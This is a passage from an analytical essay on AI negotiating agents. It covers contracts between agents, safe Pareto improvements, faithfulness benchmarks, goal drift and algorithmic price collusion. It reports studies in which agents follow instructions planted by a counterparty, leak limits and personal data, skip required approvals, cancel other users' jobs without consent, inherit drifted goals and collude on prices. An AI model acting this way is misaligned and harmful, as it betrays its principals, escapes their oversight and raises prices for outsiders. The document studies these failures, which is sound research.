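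They proved that if every agent can see everything that happens, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every stable outcome has the largest possible total reward. An outcome is stable if no agent could do better by changing its plan at any point. But the agent making the proposal takes the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma with honest and padded forecasts, each side makes $1 without a contract and $3 if both cooperate. The supplier's agent could propose a contract that secures cooperation and charge the hospital $2 for signing. The hospital would end up with $1, the same as without a contract, and the supplier with $5. The theorem fails if more than one agent can make proposals.

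Christoffersen and colleagues compared these contracts with a single controller that chose every agent's actions to maximise their total reward, which is about as close as possible to a perfectly kept joint objective. In the more complex simulations, selfish agents with contracts did at least as well as the controller in almost every case, provided they used a training method designed for contracts. One likely reason is that the number of combined actions a controller must search grows exponentially with the number of agents.

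Here the agents approve the contract themselves, choosing from a menu that the researchers wrote. Each agent still maximises its own reward, so no agent's objective has changed. A purchasing officer could give similar advance permission, for instance by letting an agent promise up to $300 for early delivery.

### Giving representatives a different objective

Some results do involve agents that pursue something other than what their principals want. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts more than its own. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both commissions will arm. If both then demand the desert, they go to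 war and each country gets a payoff of −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

The parliaments can't predict what their commissions will do, but they can still prevent war. Each orders its commission not to raise an army and to score a clash of demands as −3, as if it were a war. An unarmed clash is actually harmless and leaves each country with 1.

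| What the commissions do | Result with armies | How they score it without armies | What the countries get without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers either way, so they should make the same choices. Each country then gets what it would have got before, except that 1 replaces −3. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because no principal can end up worse off, however the representatives play. But the guarantee assumes that representatives play two games the same way if the numbers are the same. A language model that knew there were no armies might demand the desert more freely, regardless of the scores in its instructions.

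This is the clearest example of a gain from agents with objectives their principals don't share. But the parliaments, not the commissions, make the change. They do so publicly before play starts, and each order applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, since a country that disarmed alone could be invaded. In a follow-up, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the scores the representatives use in this framework typically have no connection with what the principals want. A commission therefore can't tell from its scores whether the new game is better for its country, so someone who knows what the country wants has to judge that.

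A similar guarantee is possible without altering anyone's payoffs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a method called renegotiation, in which each side hands its decision to a program. The programs first work out what they would normally do. If the result would be wasteful, they both switch to an outcome that is at least as good for each side.

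Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, generated 350,000 random two-player games and measured how often various methods produced a safe improvement. Changing the representatives' objectives worked in 6.4% of the games. Agreeing in advance on a single outcome, without changing objectives, worked in 7.5%.

Token games with payments did far better, at 46.3%. In a token game, the players first commit to the real actions and payments that will follow from each combination of moves, then write down their moves, which have no meaning of their own. They play for their own real payoffs throughout. But in 71% of the games where this worked, only one player could gain.

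One advantage of altered objectives was that, where they worked, the two players nearly always preferred the same change, so they had little to argue about. Games with random payoffs may not resemble glove orders much, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. But the gap between 6.4% and 46.3% is large enough to suggest that someone looking for mutual gains should try payments first.

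### One agent for two principals

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers a single agent that serves two principals from the start. This line of work is called negotiable reinforcement learning, as in the title of an earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017).

In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. A robot that cuts the cake in half gives each 20. A robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green looks better to both, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

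Critch and Russell prove that a robot following this policy must shift weight towards whichever of Alice and Bob predicted better. Suppose two hospitals share a purchasing agent that starts by giving each a weight of 0.5. The first hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that glove prices will rise by June, and the second thinks 80%. If prices rise, the agent multiplies each hospital's weight by the probability that hospital gave, which yields 0.1 and 0.4, then rescales the weights to 0.2 and 0.8 so that they add up to 1. A dollar saved for the second hospital now counts four times as much as a dollar saved for the first.

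Principals might accept such a rule beforehand because each expects to win, but they can't both be right, so the mutual gain exists only in their expectations. Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing. The total is 30, but it would have been 40 if the robot had cut the cake in half.

Alice and Bob choose the robot's policy before the robot exists, and each knows what the other believes. The robot's priorities can shift a lot, but only by a rule that Alice and Bob picked. If they had separate agents that agreed on the same rule between themselves, Alice could lose her half of the cake over a bet her agent made without her knowledge.

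### Contracts between language models

All these results assume that players reason well and that someone enforces their commitments. Wyse and colleagues used CT-Bench, a two-player board game, to test how language models do in practice. Each player crosses a 4-by-4 board from one corner to the opposite one, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. Both players have two green chips, and the rest of their chips are all red for one player and all blue for the other. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. Otherwise it scores nothing. The researchers told each model to be selfish and care only about its own score.

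On 20 of the 80 boards, both players could finish alone. On another 20, each needed the other's chips, and on the remaining 40, only the blue player needed help. GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models each played against a copy of itself. Players could promise chips for each other's later steps, but the promises weren't binding. The smaller Qwen model broke 94% of its promises.

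Wyse and colleagues then tested three types of binding contract, which players could sign before the first move. A code contract listed the squares each player would pay for, and the software carried it out. A plain-language contract also set out who would pay for which squares, but a separate model judged which moves it applied to. A points contract did not mention squares and transferred up to 20 points when a player reached the goal.

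| Contract | Average share of the maximum joint score | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
| Code | 89% | 79% |
| Plain language | 75% | 57% |
| Points | 78% | 62% |

The code contract helped most, apparently because players no longer had to rely on promises. It helped less in a version of the game where they could swap chips on the spot, raising the joint score only from 81% to 84%. Under the plain-language contract, players seemed to treat the contract as all the cooperation they needed, and made too few further trades to reach the goal. The judge wasn't the problem, since it made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves.

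The boards where only one player needs help are the best test of the first premise. Suppose the blue player needs a single red chip. Without it, red scores 70 and blue scores 0. If red provides the chip, red drops to 65 and blue rises to 75. A red player with a joint objective would help and lose 5 points. A selfish red player wants something in return, and the points contract allows this. On one such board, two copies of GPT-4.1 agreed that blue would give red 18 points, which would leave red with 83 and blue with 57. The total is the same 140 that the joint objective would produce, but both players score more than they would without the chip.

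Most pairs didn't manage this. With the points contract, both players beat what they could have scored alone on only 10% of these boards, up from none without a contract. The code contract raised the blue player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to red's. These models evidently missed many gains available under their existing objectives.

CT-Bench doesn't settle the matter. The models were not the strongest available in 2026, and all except GPT-4.1 played each board only once with each contract. The software also showed both players their best routes. More importantly, Wyse and colleagues never let a pair adopt a joint objective, so nobody knows whether one would have captured some of the 11% that the code contract did not.

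### Separate agents or a shared one

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) seems at first to supply the missing evidence. It compares teams of agents, each representing one user, against a single coordinator that served every user. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for merging code, patients booking at a full clinic, and groups ordering food or travel together. The users' wishes conflicted but left room for compromise. Teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting, even when the agents could message each other.

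With Claude Opus 5, for example, teams sharing the computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. In the clinic, an agent had to get an urgent patient seen in time and find a new slot for the patient it displaced. When the facts about a patient were scattered over several calls, teams running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol did both 57% of the time, while the coordinator did so 93% of the time.

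The coordinator had every user's request in front of it and couldn't leave a decision to someone else, which may explain much of the gap. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that separate objectives cause the trouble or that agents should be free to merge them. In the group orders, someone had usually sent the crucial request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent hadn't read it before committing. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. This rescued 73% of them, compared with 46% for a plain rerun.

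In the clinic, every agent was told to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information that came through another caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Each agent still worked for its own patient, but the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

A common aim did help with the computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent, with no jobs of its own, and told it to get the most value out of the whole budget. When they also told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight Claude agents outperformed the coordinator. However, the researchers had chosen that aim, and every user kept their own agent.

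In the same setting, the group's total score could improve while individual users were left worse off. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, and episodes with such interference usually scored higher than those without it.

*Worse Together* is therefore better evidence for a shared agent, or shared priorities, that humans choose. This is easy to arrange inside the hospital, where wards that share a glove budget have the same employer, who can appoint a coordinator and decide which ward comes first. The hospital and its supplier have no common employer, so both would have to consent to a shared agent. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a team lead won't always be available when agents from different users encounter one another. An aim that the agents agreed on themselves would be most useful there, but none of the main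 experiments let them agree on one.

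## Whether agents know what their principals would accept

The second premise was that an agent can tell when its principal would gain from a new objective. This requires the agent to know how its principal ranks the possible outcomes, bargain well enough to get the ones that rank highly, and keep pursuing them through a long exchange with a counterparty that wants something else. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. A skilled negotiator may win concessions its principal doesn't care about, and an agent that understands its principal well may still reveal the worst terms the principal would accept when asked.

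### Guessing which books people like

Anthropic measured the first ability in Project Swap, its book-trading experiment of September 2026. Before their agent started trading, each employee spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Participants also ranked ten books themselves. Anthropic reports that their rankings agreed with their agents' on 61% of pairs, which it calls "surprisingly good for such a short conversation".

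Ten books make 45 pairs. Coin tosses would get 22 or 23 right, and an agent at 61% gets about 27. Some of its 18 mistakes presumably involve books the person found about equally appealing, so those mistakes matter little. But this is a modest improvement on guessing, and whether it is good enough depends on how serious a wrong guess would be.

Suppose the hospital's agent expects the joint-surplus deal to save the hospital $300 on delivery. If the agent has misjudged what the hospital wants, the hospital could lose as much as $2,000 to the supplier through the price. An agent that is right with probability *p* breaks even when 300*p* = 2,000(1 − *p*), which makes *p* about 87%. If the possible loss were also $300, the agent would only need to be right just over half the time. The 61% figure may not carry over from novels to gloves, but in either case the agent needs to know its principal's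 wishes better as the possible loss grows relative to the gain.

In some ways a purchasing agent has an easier job than a book trader. It has been told to get the "lowest price", so it knows that the hospital prefers 7.5 cents to 8, all else being equal. It may also have years of invoices and stock records to read, whereas the book traders had one chat to go on. Anthropic found that the book market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their participants, not because of how they traded. Better records and longer interviews should therefore help.

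They won't help with everything, because an agent can understand someone's tastes and still not know their circumstances. In Anthropic's Project Deal, one agent correctly predicted which snowboard its person would like, but bought him one identical to the one he already owned. The hospital's agent could make the reverse mistake with the delay deal if it counted the gloves in the second storeroom without knowing they had expired.

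A principal may also never have considered how much the other side's gain should count, and principals differ on this. Before Project Deal's market opened, a participant named Mark told Claude that he was trading with coworkers, wanted them to think of him as nice, and saw the market as a chance to help people take up hobbies. Another, Brian, wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Mark might have welcomed something like the joint-surplus deal, which would have annoyed Brian. An agent that had only discussed snowboards with them couldn't have known who would accept it. A hospital may have no settled view about its supplier's profits, in which case the agent has nothing to predict until somebody asks the hospital.

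### Taking a worse book so that others get one

Some Project Swap agents settled for worse books so that everybody got a book. At first, these agents seem to have given up their principals' objectives for a shared objective.

The agents' instructions suggest a more ordinary explanation, because these agents were apparently in the group told to look after everybody, not the group told to be ruthless. Such an agent had two goals before it met anyone, and it gave up some of one for the other when they conflicted. It would presumably have made the same choice of books if offered it before trading began, so comparing its rankings before and after the deal would show no change in its objective.

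The verdict would be different for an agent that was ordered to be ruthless but agreed during trading to look after everybody. It would have given up its goal of getting the best book for its person, and that person would have had no say in the change.

It is harder to establish whether the employees would have approved, because they ranked only books, not outcomes for their colleagues. Someone who got their sixth choice might have been happy to learn that it had saved a colleague from getting nothing, but their ranking of ten titles would show only that the agent had done badly.

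### Stronger and weaker bargainers

Project Deal tested the second ability, bargaining, by secretly giving some participants a weaker agent. In the two runs that mixed models, people represented by Claude Opus 4.5 closed about two more deals each than people represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold at least twice over the four runs. For the same item, an Opus seller got an estimated $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, each about a fifth of the median price. The difference could be much larger on a single item, such as a broken folding bike that went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

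People hardly noticed the difference. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) suggests this was because people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got.

That would be true of most real markets, but it can't be the whole explanation here, because Anthropic showed participants what they had bought and sold in each of the four runs before they ranked them. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them preferred the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run, and 28 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. Perhaps people are bad at judging deals even when they can see the alternatives. Or perhaps they cared more about which things they ended up with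 than about a few dollars, and an agent that haggled poorly sometimes got them something they liked better. On the second reading, an agent that is better at getting good prices doesn't necessarily know better what someone wants.

For the hospital, price matters more, and the purchasing officer sees only one set of results. An agent that had adopted the joint-surplus objective might pay 8.5 cents when it could have paid 7.5. The officer would see an order that was below the ceiling, on time, and from a pleasant supplier, and would probably rate it as fair. The $1,000 loss wouldn't appear anywhere. A principal's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent was right to change its objective.

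### Contracts that lose money

Project Deal's agents had to work out what their principals wanted. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, removed that difficulty by giving each model a formula for its own side's profit. They ran 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer over a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller 30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The two took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

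A buyer with low demand might order 40 units and expect to sell 36 of them for a total of 2,160. The units cost the seller 1,200 to make. Any payment between 1,200 and 2,160 leaves both sides with a profit, but at 2,300 the buyer loses 140. The researchers told both agents to reject any offer that would lose them money.

Liang and Xu tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, playing against copies of themselves in the main experiment:

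| Tier | Models | Share of the largest possible profit | Contracts that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The baseline models were given the formula and told to refuse bad contracts, but still signed them almost a fifth of the time. Unlike the other seven models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B can't work through a problem before they answer. These losses look like calculation errors, which better models almost never make. Ordinary software can also catch them, and Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for firms that use weaker models.

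The flagships still differed in how they split the profit. When copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. If these shares carried over to the glove order, where the two sides have $2,000 to divide, the hospital would get $800 with OpenAI agents on both sides and $1,400 with Qwen agents. No one instructed the models to favour buyers or sellers. They seem to have learned these tendencies in training, and a hospital could easily mistake the resulting price for a market price.

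A more capable model also didn't always get the better deal. It did among OpenAI's models, where a GPT-5.2 buyer won 37.9% of the profit from a GPT-5.2 seller and the smaller GPT-5-mini won 35.2%. But when flagship models from different companies negotiated, Qwen3-Max did worst as a seller, keeping 27%. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so its finding that the stronger model gets better prices may not extend to a market where each firm picks its own AI supplier.

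### Orders that differ from preferences on purpose

Liang and Xu also varied how patient each side was. They gave each agent a number such as 0.9, meaning that a profit agreed one round later would count for 90% as much, and told it the other agent's number. These numbers explained 90% of the variation that the experiment was designed to produce in the split.

In the standard theory of bargaining, a party that minds delay less can hold out for a larger share. People who bargain for themselves don't choose how patient they are, but a firm that bargains through an AI agent can set the agent's patience as a number, which needn't match how much delay hurts the firm. Liang and Xu found that choosing this number well raised a firm's payoff, although the best choice depended on the model and on which side it took.

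This complicates the idea that an agent should act on what its principal really wants. Imagine the hospital urgently needs gloves, and the purchasing officer tells the agent to negotiate as though they could wait a month. The agent sees from the stock records that the wards will run short within days, and starts to put speed ahead of price. It is right about what the hospital needs, but it has lost the bargaining position the officer set up, and the supplier will charge more. Knowing a principal's preferences isn't enough to justify replacing the instructions, because the principal may have had a reason for making the two differ.

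The experiments disagree on how much instructions matter. In Project Deal, sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but in their interviews they had also asked for prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, aggression had no significant effect. In Project Swap, the choice of model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did. But Liang and Xu report that prompt strategy was a central factor in the results of Curhan and Vaccaro's negotiation competition, for which 286 people wrote prompts.

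These findings are compatible if the instructions differed in kind. "Negotiate hard" adds little to what a model already does. A contestant trying to win a tournament might write a detailed strategy, and Inject+Voss went as far as prompt injection. Carefully designed text apparently has a strong effect, unlike a sentence about style in a system prompt, and the supplier's agent can write such text too.

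### Keeping a limit, and keeping it secret

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether agents stay faithful when the other side uses such text. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, turns duties from agency law into checks that software can run on a record of the negotiation. It has 252 situations, including refund disputes, medical bills and the sale of a bicycle, and runs each one with seven different tactics by the other side.

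Each agent gets a mandate with two thresholds. An agent buying gloves for a hospital, for example, might be free to accept any price up to 8 cents, but have to ask the hospital about prices between 8 and 9 cents and reject anything higher. The agent can consult a simulated principal at any time, which uses one turn. Some facts and documents are confidential. In 10% of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists and the agent should leave.

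The counterparty follows fixed rules, so every model faces the same opponent. If the agent reveals its limit, the counterparty offers exactly that and refuses to improve the offer. In one episode, an internet provider offered a customer a credit of $140. The customer's agent asked for $165 but said it would accept $145 or more, and the customer got $145.

Liu counts an episode as a faithful success if it ends correctly and the agent hasn't accepted terms below its limit, skipped a required approval or revealed confidential information. A simple program that Liu wrote with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built succeeded 92% of the time. Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranged from 6% to 75%. The table shows five of them. Its figures are percentages of all episodes, except the last, which is a percentage of only the episodes where the counterparty planted an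 instruction in its message.

| Model | Faithful success | Deal below the limit | Required approval missing | Limit revealed | Planted instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50 | 5 | 4 | 33 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38 | 3 | 13 | 18 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 12 | 40 | 57 |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6 | 3 | 20 | 80 | 40 |

Across all 17 models, 48% of the 13,755 agreements involved at least one breach. Mostly the agents respected the limit but revealed it, or accepted a deal they should have asked about, so 48% is not the share of deals the principal would have refused. Fifteen of the models went below the limit in at most 6% of episodes, and only the two smallest Qwen models did so more often. Revealing the limit can still do severe damage. When Liu made the simple program disclose the limit in one sentence added to its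 messages, its average share of the available gain fell from 70% to nothing.

An agent that adopts a joint objective and stops bluffing takes the same risk if its counterparty hasn't also switched. Many of these models already disclosed the information without being promised cooperation in return.

Liu also tested a case closer to a change in what the principal wants. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through. The principal told the agents about the change, so they didn't have to infer it. Even so, 13% of the agreements they reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. An agent that can overlook a new instruction from its principal probably won't follow an older one reliably either.

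False deadlines and invented legal limits made almost no difference to faithful success. Planted instructions lowered it in every model, by 12 percentage points on average. In one episode, the agent supplied a customer's address and passport number in response to a request disguised as an automated compliance check. So these models were fairly good at ignoring false arguments about the deal, but much worse at ignoring text that looked like an order. However, the seven tactics did not include an offer to pursue a common aim, which is neither an obvious lie nor an order.

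Liu tried several remedies on Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of duties in the prompt had no significant effect on faithful success. A guard written in ordinary code blocked nearly all the unauthorised agreements but did not prevent disclosures, because it didn't read the messages. Instructions borrowed from another benchmark reduced breaches mainly by lowering the share of episodes that ended in agreement, from 59% to 26%.

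Liu tested weaker agents than the strongest a hospital could buy. The largest has 120 billion weights, and Liu turned the models' reasoning off or set it to low. The counterparty was also harsher than most, since current language models often fail to exploit the other side's limit even when they have learned it. Liang and Xu's results with flagship models suggest that better models will rarely sign a deal below a clear numerical limit, but they are less reassuring about whether those models will keep secrets or seek approval. Among the Gemma and Qwen models, Liu found no statistically significant improvement with size on any duty.

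### Drifting away from a goal

An agent may also drift from its objective without any single message causing it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models trade shares in a simulation, gave each one a goal in its system prompt, and then exposed it to pressure towards a competing goal. All the models drifted to some degree. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a novel. Drift tended to go with a growing tendency to match patterns in the context as it got longer, so an agent could continue a behaviour because it had already behaved that way.

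*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in the same simulation. Most of them held to their goals even under adversarial pressure. The researchers then started some models partway through, with a record of trades by a weaker agent that had already drifted, and many of the newer models continued in that agent's direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A smaller set of experiments in a simulated emergency room, where the agent decided which patients to treat first, gave preliminary signs of the same weakness.

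The hospital could reproduce this setup by accident. Suppose it has used a cheap model for six months, and that model has gradually begun to favour one supplier. The hospital then upgrades to a much better model and gives it the old notes and transcripts so that the new model doesn't have to start from nothing. The new model would probably resist if the supplier asked it outright to ignore cheaper quotes. But the transcripts repeatedly show "the hospital's agent" turning those quotes down, and the new model may conclude that this is how the job is done.

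Developers can't assume that a model which ranks instructions correctly won't drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, how well a model followed the instruction hierarchy, the rule that some sources of instructions outrank others, was a poor guide to whether it would drift. A plausible reason is that the hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, and a record of past trades isn't an instruction.

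None of this is evidence about how agents respond to proposed agreements. In the trading simulation, nobody offered the agent a deal in which both sides would adopt a new objective. A model might resist drift for a million words and still accept the joint-surplus deal at once because it had considered the proposal and approved of it. Another might drift badly in a long simulation but reject every explicit proposal, since a proposal is easier to recognise as a departure from its orders.

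Drift does matter after an agreement. The hospital's agent might pool its gains with the supplier's for a single order, intending to go back to seeking the lowest price next month. Its context would then contain a long record of choices made for the benefit of both firms. If the agent treats that record as a pattern to follow, it could keep making such choices after the deal ends, and the next agent could inherit the pattern. An expiry date in the agreement wouldn't necessarily help, because it would end the duty to share but leave the record in the agent's context. A better safeguard would be to start each month's order in a fresh context, with the officer's original instructions and no record of the pooled order.

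## Price collusion and agreements that harm outsiders

The third premise in the case for letting agents revise their objectives was that the change harms nobody else. Taken literally, this is false of almost any deal. If the hospital buys its gloves from one supplier, another loses the sale. Few people would object, because competition for the hospital's order keeps gloves cheap. A more plausible premise is that agents' agreements don't leave outsiders worse off than ordinary competition would.

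Prices are a good way to test this because economists can calculate what competing firms would charge in a simulated market and compare that with what agents charge. If competition would have lowered the price of gloves to 8 cents, the 9-cent minimum in the price-floor deal costs the hospital an extra $1,000 per order.

A joint objective could hurt the hospital just as much. If the agents of two competing suppliers maximised their combined profit, they would charge what a monopolist would. In the experiments on binding contracts between agents, success was measured by the players' total payoff. A cartel does very well by that measure because its customers aren't players, so their losses aren't counted.

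### Three ways to reach the same price

Reid and colleagues distinguish explicit collusion, in which agents openly discuss how to do best together, from tacit collusion, in which each agent concludes from its rivals' behaviour that competing hard is unprofitable. The price-floor deal is explicit. But if the two agents had never exchanged a message, and each had noticed that the other matched every price cut within a day, both might still have stopped cutting prices, and the hospital would have paid just as much.

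Prices can also be high without coordination. Suppose both suppliers ask the same language model what to charge, and the model by default adds 2 cents to the 7-cent cost. Both will quote 9 cents, even though neither considers the other's price.

None of these has to change an agent's objective, as the price floor example showed. An agent that stops undercutting because it expects retaliation has learned a fact about its rival, and it would resume undercutting if the rival stopped watching. Two agents that share a pricing habit had it before they entered the market. The exception is a pact in which each agent agrees to count the other firm's profit as its own.

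*Colosseum* (2026), which studies agents meant to cooperate as a team, defines "collusion" differently, as a measurable departure from the objective the agents were given. A price cartel is nearly the opposite, because it serves the objective each firm gave its agent. If a supplier required approval only for changes of objective, its agent could collude in any of these three ways without asking for approval.

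### How punishment keeps prices up

One weakness of cartels is that each member can gain by cheating. Suppose two suppliers each earn $500 a month while both charge 9 cents. If one undercuts the other, it earns $900 that month. The other then cuts its price too, and competition leaves each with $100 a month from then on.

Whether cheating pays depends on how patient the sellers are. Let δ be the value today of a dollar next month. In this example, undercutting pays if δ is below 0.5 and loses money if δ is above it. In general, let C be a seller's monthly profit at the high price, D its profit in the month it undercuts, and N its monthly profit once competition returns. The high price can last only if, for both sellers,

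δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this standard result to sellers that can't always see what their rivals charge. If a rival notices a price cut with probability ρ, the threshold rises to (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)). A supplier whose rival notices only one cut in four needs a δ of at least 0.8 to resist cheating.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple pricing programs can learn on their own to punish a competitor for undercutting them. The programs used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from every price it could charge next, given the prices both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and adjusts its estimates according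 to what it earns. Two such programs ended up charging more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other cut its price too, then gradually raised it again over several periods.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the test by copying a running market and forcing one seller in the copy to lower its price. One period later, the rival had cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the first seller lost money overall.

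These programs need an enormous amount of practice, though. Keppo and colleagues trained some until the programs' choices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row, which would take 274 years for a supplier that set one price a day. Other learning methods often don't collude at all. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated markets where two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Most of the standard learning programs they tried ended up near the competitive price.

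### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated into 2026) that language models reach high prices without such training. In their market, two firms sell similar products that cost $1 to make, and buyers shift gradually towards the cheaper one. Competing firms would charge $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge $1.92.

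In the main experiment, a separate GPT-4 agent set each firm's price for 300 periods. Each agent received both firms' prices for up to 100 past periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. It had to infer how buyers responded to prices. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and no one told them that their competitor was a program. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion to cooperate or avoid price wars.

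Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the agent's instructions, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to explore different strategies. The first added that it should not do anything that would undermine profitability, and the second added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions. With the second, they averaged $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the first, they were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the maximum.

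Fish and colleagues asked agents with each version whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, and both answered yes 20 times out of 20. The sentence seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to rather than what they knew. A firm could therefore raise its customers' prices by choosing the wording that sounds more responsible.

Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, found a similarly surprising result in a much smaller test. Two Gemini agents chose how much to produce of two products. When their instructions mentioned efficiency, they divided the market completely after two rounds, with each firm dominating one product. When they were instructed to dominate the competition, they divided it only partly, after five rounds. Jain and Kiran describe only one ten-round run of each, so the difference could be due to chance.

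A firm might unintentionally choose prompts that lead its agents to collude. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose prompts were automatically tuned for profit. They colluded more stably than untuned agents, and continued to do so in markets they hadn't been tuned on. Companies routinely test different prompts and keep whichever performs best. If they measure performance by profit, this could select for collusion.

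### Fear of price wars

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues read the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences about plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then rewound the runs to various early periods and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on average. Worry about price wars therefore raises prices, but 4 cents is only a small part of the gap between competitive and monopoly prices.

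Fish and colleagues also told the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should weaken the threat of retaliation. The average price hardly moved, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future made the models consider it more. Keppo and colleagues instead gave their agents an explicit discount factor, δ. Two agents colluded when δ was 0.95 and charged the competitive price when it was 0. The two studies used different models, which may explain the different results, but a number may also be harder to misread than a sentence about preferring early profits.

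Fish and colleagues also noticed that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, which looks like punishment. Tran and Yu show that this is weak evidence of punishment. A seller that cares only about today's profit will also partly match a rival's price cut, because it would otherwise lose too many customers. One model that Tran and Yu instructed to ignore the future showed the same pattern in its prices.

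In their own test, Tran and Yu examined how nine kinds of language-model agent with no special training responded to forced price cuts. Only GPT-5.2 retaliated. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximising today's profit would have matched about 37% of it. Yet its prices reached the cartel level in only two of eight sessions. Many of the other agents appeared to price by rules of thumb. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, which shouldn't affect how competitive a market is, six of the seven agents tested this way priced either more or less competitively than before.

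Some of what researchers have called collusion may therefore be miscalculation. Customers pay the same either way, but the cause affects the remedy. A better model may correct a pricing mistake, but an agent that punishes competitors could become more effective at it as models improve. Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first version of the instructions. Prices averaged $1.79, still above the competitive level after two years of progress.

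### Closer to real markets

In most of these experiments, an agent competes against a copy of itself. Keppo and colleagues used a DeepSeek reasoning model to test what happens when sellers differ, and repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini. The table shows how far average prices ended up from the competitive level.

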